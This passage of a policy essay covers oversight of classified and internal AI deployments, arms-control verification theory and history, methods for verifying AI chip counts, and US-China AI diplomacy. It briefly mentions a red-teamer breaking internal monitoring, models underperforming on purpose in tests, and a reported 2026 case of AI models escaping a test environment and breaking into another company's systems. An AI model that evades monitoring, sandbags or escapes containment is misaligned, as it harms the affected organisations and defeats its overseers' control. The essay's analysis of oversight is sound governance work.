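The third should be available whatever happens to the other two. Auditors should also be able to report that the agency refused them access. Financial auditors already do something similar when they cannot get the evidence they need.

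Once the audit report is finished, someone has to notice when it goes out of date. The agency could report changes itself, which takes few resources but depends on its staff understanding their own system. Software on the closed network could alert the inspector general whenever someone changes the model, its tools or its settings. This would catch changes that staff forgot to report, but the software's records would be another secret to guard. Auditors could also return at short notice. Whichever method an agency uses, the public version of the report should carry an expiry date so that outsiders can see when nobody has renewed the audit.

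### Disclosing internal deployments

Companies face a milder form of the same problem when they use unreleased models on their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should report about models that do sensitive internal jobs, such as AI research or producing training data. The paper includes models that are also sold to the public, because a released model can still do risky work inside the company.

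The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Examples include what share of its internal computing a company gives to these models, whether a model typically works for seconds or days without human direction, and how often a human expert reviews its changes to the training process. Others cover whether the company has tried to get a model past its own monitoring, and which uses it forbids. Companies would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They would also report benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

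Companies worry about exposing their methods and embarrassing themselves. Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries cannot remove the risk of embarrassment, but argue that companies are better off finding problems early. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Stix and colleagues propose that companies document a system's abilities and safeguards before using it internally, and share the document with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A special board would oversee internal use. Stix and colleagues also suggest that the government could offer companies help with energy and security in return.

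An intelligence agency's answers about governance would be the easiest to make public. The agency can publish which uses it forbids, how staff report incidents and how often it reviews its rules. It could probably also say whether its systems work without direction for minutes or for days. It would have to restrict information about capabilities, specific tasks and the details of monitoring to cleared overseers. A company would also keep much of this information confidential, so classification mostly changes who receives it.

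### Safety features for a government AGI project

A government might build the most advanced AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. It proposes seven features that would make such a project safer, but does not argue for having one.

| Feature | Would it survive classification? |
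|---|---|
| Fast reporting of dangers to the project's leaders, with protection for dissenters | Yes, inside the project. Protection for people who go to the press probably would not. |
| Rules for pausing development | Yes, but the public could not tell whether a pause had happened. |
| An expert board that can block new training runs | Yes, if its members keep their clearances when they say no. |
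| Internal audit and a separate team to estimate risks | Yes, though both would work for the project they check. |
| A division to follow rivals and plan for diplomatic crises | Yes. Much of this is ordinary intelligence work. |
| Research on verifying international agreements | Partly. Other states would need to inspect the technology. |
| Limits on the use of AI to speed up the research | The limits could be public. The research plans probably could not. |

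Technical staff would report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more chips. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. The threshold for a report should be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to act.

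For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any official could write a message, but only the NSA could transmit it. An AI project should not copy this restriction, because whoever controls transmission could block a warning about their own work.

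Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case, and the channel would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it. Classification weakens this anonymity, because if only twelve people know about a test result, leaders can probably guess who complained. Classification also weakens the board. Congress could give it the power to stop a training run, but a president might revoke the clearance of any member who used that power.

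### Leaks and dependence

Auditing a classified AI system gives more people access to it, which increases the risk of leaks. The risk is most serious for the weights, which a thief could use immediately, and for the names of human sources. Auditors can do most of their work without either, and they can leave their notes in the building. The agency can also divide the work so that most auditors see only one part of the system. But at least one lead auditor must see all of it, or the audit will miss problems that appear only when the parts are combined, as overseers missed the National Reconnaissance Office's billions in unspent money.

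A harder objection to using cleared auditors is that they depend on the agency that clears them. The agency can delay an inconvenient auditor's clearance for a year, or withdraw it, without disputing any of the auditor's findings. The usual rules on auditor independence mostly cover financial ties and don't address this problem.

An agency other than the one being audited could issue the clearances, and the inspector general could assign auditors from the pool at random, so that the audited agency could not choose friendly ones. Auditors could serve fixed terms and be paid from a budget the audited agency does not control. None of this would stop a president determined to remove an auditor, but Congress could at least require a report to the intelligence committees explaining why each time an auditor lost access before finishing the work.

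## Giving other states assurance about AI they cannot freely inspect

An American agency can give an auditor a security clearance, but it will not give one to a Chinese official. If the United States and China agreed to limit what they do with AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to give foreign experts access to its best models. Verification, or checking that another state is keeping an agreement, nearly always reveals more than whether that state is complying.

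### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the same balance of power. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely do because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but the paper argues that this cannot be the whole answer, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

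In their model, state B could secretly develop a new weapon, and state A could respond with war, sabotage or weapons of its own. Under a deal, B holds back and A rewards it with concessions. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B can be trusted to comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded, S is the most A can offer as a reward, G is what B would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

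Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The monitoring then has to catch unfinished work at least 39% of the time. If B could work faster, so that λ was 0.2, that minimum would rise to 94%.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. The more B opens up, the better A would do in a war, and at some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections are good enough to catch 60% of cheating. In the slower case, both states would accept any detection rate between 39% and 60%, but in the faster case no rate would satisfy both, so no deal is possible.

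In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, however quickly B could build the weapon and however decisive it was. This implies that the prospect of a decisive lead in AI would not by itself rule out an agreement. The obstacle is that the inspections needed to prevent such a lead would expose too much else.

States can do without inspections when spying is enough to verify an agreement. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

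Negotiators have sometimes found ways to inspect that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead let American inspectors monitor one Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

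In Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Inspections could have endangered him, because the office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

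The Iraq case also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that both sides know how much an inspection would endanger the inspected state. American officials largely did not know this, so a misunderstanding that the model leaves out was partly to blame. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this trade-off may not have caused all of that spending.

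### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman has since helped extend the theory to technologies that have both civilian and military uses, which is nearly all of them. The extension asks how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. When the technology is everywhere, looking closely reveals more secrets. A study of 24 military technologies found roughly this pattern:

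| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: deals with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or tightly limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no deals |

Satellites are an example of a technology that became harder to regulate by treaty, because its military and civilian uses became hard to tell apart and inspections risked revealing too much. Early military satellites were easy to recognise, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle,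 which the Americans considered civilian. Inspecting the Shuttle might have settled the dispute, but the Americans thought inspections would expose too much.

AI also seems to belong in the bottom right corner, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both are widespread. The same model can search for flaws in a company's own software or in a foreign ministry's, and armies and businesses are putting AI into almost everything. The study concludes that agreements to limit military AI will face insurmountable problems, and suggests that states regulate how they use AI instead of what AI they possess.

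That is too pessimistic, or at least goes beyond the evidence. The study deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements begin by counting chips. The study also acknowledges a drawback of its advice to regulate behaviour, which is that other states learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

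Biology falls in the same category, and its one major treaty shows how weak a ban can be without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, bans developing and producing biological weapons. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's main provisions when it signed. Between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to build a large new programme around genetic engineering. The documents are still secret, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision mainly from interviews with former weapons scientists. The programme's main scientific champion was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had impressed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and who may have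 cared more about getting money for Soviet biology than about weapons. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal.

President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. When Soviet officials visited its former laboratories in August 1972, the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on such weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Senior intelligence officers probably knew this was false, but the scientists had no way to check. The United States had in fact given up its weapons, but without verification this did little to reassure its main rival.

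Most of the new programme was hidden inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Biopreparat had 52 sites, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of activity at any of them. At its height it probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the defence ministry's own biological sites perhaps another 15,000. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent. Davis had studied the Soviet programme for British defence intelligence, so he knew the evidence well, but he also had reason to stress a threat his superiors had neglected.

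This programme stayed hidden with tens of thousands of employees, although small programmes are usually easier to keep secret. Strict compartmentalisation and a closed society helped. The civilian cover was also believable, because a factory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that grows anthrax.

In April 1979, an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the authorities blamed contaminated meat, culled more than 100 stray dogs and other animals, and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Davis recalls that a senior British official still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous".

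Britain and the United States learned much of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In January 1991 a British and American team made a first, secret visit to Biopreparat sites. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and described much more of the programme.

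In April 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the programme, and that year he publicly admitted that it had violated the treaty. Russian officials confirmed its existence to the Americans and the British that September. In a joint statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. Zilinskas notes elsewhere that most people outside the security world learned of the programme only in 1994, when a British newspaper named Pasechnik.

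Even after the admission, foreign experts never got into the defence ministry's sites, and under Vladimir Putin Russian officials went back to saying that the programme had been purely defensive. In 2021 the US State Department explicitly assessed for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that talks on strengthening the treaty ended 2025 in procedural deadlock.

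Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme either. Davis says its leaders expected arms control to become more intrusive and worked on small mobile factories that inspectors could not find. But inspections would have made cheating on this scale much harder and more expensive.

### Why nuclear material is easier to check

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what enters a plant with what leaves it.

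Measurements of nuclear material are never exact. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error, for example, could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly to compensate for this error.

Inspectors also learn little about undeclared material by measuring what a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed its inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers to look for hidden sites.

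Governments accept these inspections because civilian nuclear plants are fairly isolated from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not expect inspectors in a power station to learn much about the West German army. They also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

One weakness of nuclear safeguards as a model for AI is that they mostly reassure the world about countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. An AI agreement would need to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide.

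### What states could check for AI

An inspector cannot weigh an AI model, and a copy of it fits on a few disks. AI chips are physical and hard to make, so they are the nearest equivalent to plutonium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that one to three companies control many steps in the supply chain for these chips, while the goods on the main nuclear export control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

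| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Publicly known state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and data centres | How much computing power a state admits to having | Smuggled, home-made or undeclared chips | Proposals, but no international register |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and intact | Undeclared sites and past work | Routine for nuclear plants, untried between AI rivals |
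| Measuring workloads | Whether chips are busy with a large training run | Smaller runs, runs split between sites and use of a finished model | Research and early prototypes |
| Interviewing staff | Whether the official account matches what people did | Programmes the staff don't know about | An old technique that no AI agreement provides for |
| Shared tests | What a particular model can do | Models that nobody submits or that underperform on purpose | In use between allies |

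**Declaring chips.** Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each sale and checking a random sample. Countries would have to join the system to import the best chips. This would give most countries a strong reason to join, but China would have a weaker one because it makes some of its own chips and its companies have other ways of getting foreign ones. A register would reveal relatively little, though a list of data centre addresses could also help an attacker choose targets.

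**On-site inspection.** An inspector in a data centre is within a few metres of the model weights and can see how the building gets its power and cooling, which would be useful to a saboteur. To limit what inspectors see, states could use a procedure based on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random, and staff would bring those chips to a room at the entrance. Inspectors could then confirm that the chips exist without seeing how the owner had connected them.

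**Measuring workloads.** In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work. The scheme depends on hardware that both sides trust. A state that received monitoring chips from its rival would suspect a trapdoor, with good reason after Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG.

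Inspectors could also interview the staff who develop an AI system. People revealed far more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than any instrument did. But Pasechnik and Alibekov, who had worked in the programme, talked after they had left the country, and an engineer with a government minder in the room might say very little. Interviews are also risky for the state being inspected, because an engineer who can explain what a training run was for can usually explain how it worked, and a foreign interviewer may be looking for someone to recruit.

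**Shared tests** are the most developed of the five, at least between allies. In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to publish the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on a set of 41 recent browser flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

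Britain and America could test Kimi K3 because its developer had decided to release it. A government with a secret model would have to submit it for testing, and other states couldn't tell whether it was that government's best model. The score would also be sensitive, because a rival would learn from it which of its own systems were in danger. States could exchange test methods and safety findings without sharing scores for their secret models.

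All five methods work best on the training of large models. None can reliably detect an agency running a finished model on a thousand chips to search for flaws in foreign software, which is one of the more likely forms of a secret lead.

### How many missing chips would matter

Suppose a state declares 5 million advanced chips and the count could be wrong by 5%. Then 250,000 chips could be missing without an inspector being able to prove it. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, with 40% of that capacity doing useful work, then in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) they perform

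250,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 8 × 10^26 operations

This is roughly forty times the compute that Belfield says it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It is also about eight times a common legal threshold for extra scrutiny, 10^26 operations, which California uses in SB 53.

The inputs are round numbers because no country's chips have a reliable public count. The assumed speed is about that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Newer chips are faster, so the same number would do more computation.

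At these speeds, about 32,000 chips could reach the 10^26 threshold in 90 days. To rule that out, the count would have to be accurate to within 0.64%. Someone cheating over a full year would need only 8,000 chips, or 0.16% of the total.

However, the missing chips matter less if the best models need far more computing. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030, and the 250,000 missing chips would do only 0.4% of that in 90 days. This is less reassuring if training methods improve quickly.

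A small number of random checks can reveal that chips are missing. If 5% of the registered chips are not at their listed locations, checking 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 32,000 are missing, about 470 checks give a 95% chance. One missing chip doesn't prove much, because chips break and companies lose track of equipment, but a pattern of missing chips would justify a closer look.

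These checks work only for registered chips. A state that never declared the 250,000 chips could pass every random check, and other states would have to find them through spying or outward signs such as electricity use.

### Could spying and sabotage replace inspections?

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states could hold each other back without a treaty. In what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state spies on its rivals' AI projects. If one state seems about to gain a decisive lead, the others sabotage its project, first by quietly interfering with the training and, if necessary, by attacking the data centre. No state makes a bid for dominance because each expects the others to respond this way.

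The idea is attractive because it requires very little trust. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it resembles a deal without inspections, like the naval treaties. As with those treaties, spying would have to catch cheating often enough to deter it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this condition will last. Rivals can probably see and disrupt projects that need many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. The arrangement also needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to see inside a project and sabotage it. They rate the risk of war as high, though they expect the threat of sabotage to slow AI development and limit its misuse.

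Security is unlikely to stay at the level the theory requires, because no government will leave its data centres vulnerable for the sake of stability. As security improves, each side sees less of the other's work and has weaker evidence for deciding whether to attack.

False alarms are the biggest problem with sabotage. In the earlier example of an unexplained data centre on a military base, the chance that it held a secret frontier model was 24%. A government that sabotaged it would have about a three in four chance of hitting a site with no such model. The invasion of Iraq shows that a government can go to war over a weapons programme that no longer exists. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, but a state relying on sabotage has to strike before the other side has done anything visible.

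Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prefer states to build a joint ability to halt dangerous AI development. A halt would need better verification than almost any other agreement, because a single state that secretly continued development could gain a large lead. This alternative to mutual sabotage is less likely to start a war by mistake, but it faces the trade-off that sabotage was meant to avoid.

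### The diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but as far as is publicly known, they have not agreed to let each other check anything. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these were. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

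Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. Without a written agreement, the two governments can later disagree about what counts as a military decision, or about whether they agreed to anything.

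Even a written promise of human control would be hard to verify. Counting chips does not show whether an officer considered a recommendation to strike or simply approved it. An army would be very reluctant to let a rival read the records that would show this.

The incident channel is more modest and could be more useful, because it does not require inspections. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from what the company thought was an isolated test and broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick message with technical details could have helped ease tensions. But each government decides which incidents to report, and the government receiving a report may not believe it.

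On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try this because it includes both the United States and China. Human oversight is the easiest part for governments to endorse, and independent checks will be the hardest because they need someone to carry them out. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party can ease the trade-off if it reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides have to trust it. Britain has one of the best government testing bodies, but it is a close intelligence partner of the United States, so China would probably want someone else to do the checks.

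America's allies need a different kind of assurance, because they worry less that the United States will attack them with AI than that it will cut off their access to it. When the June export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Most allies cannot afford to build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run these models, and that the cost of building the best ones grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

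Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open models as a fallback. Open models are improving. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of hacking ability, up from 24% for the previous best open model. But several of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a government that doesn't want to depend on Washington may not want to depend on a Chinese developer either.

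A guarantee of access would also help allies judge American claims, because they could test the models themselves instead of relying on American reports. But the American testing framework is still secret, and Conner lists as an open question whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. So an ally that wants to use an American model to defend its power grid cannot find out whether the rules would let it have the next model.
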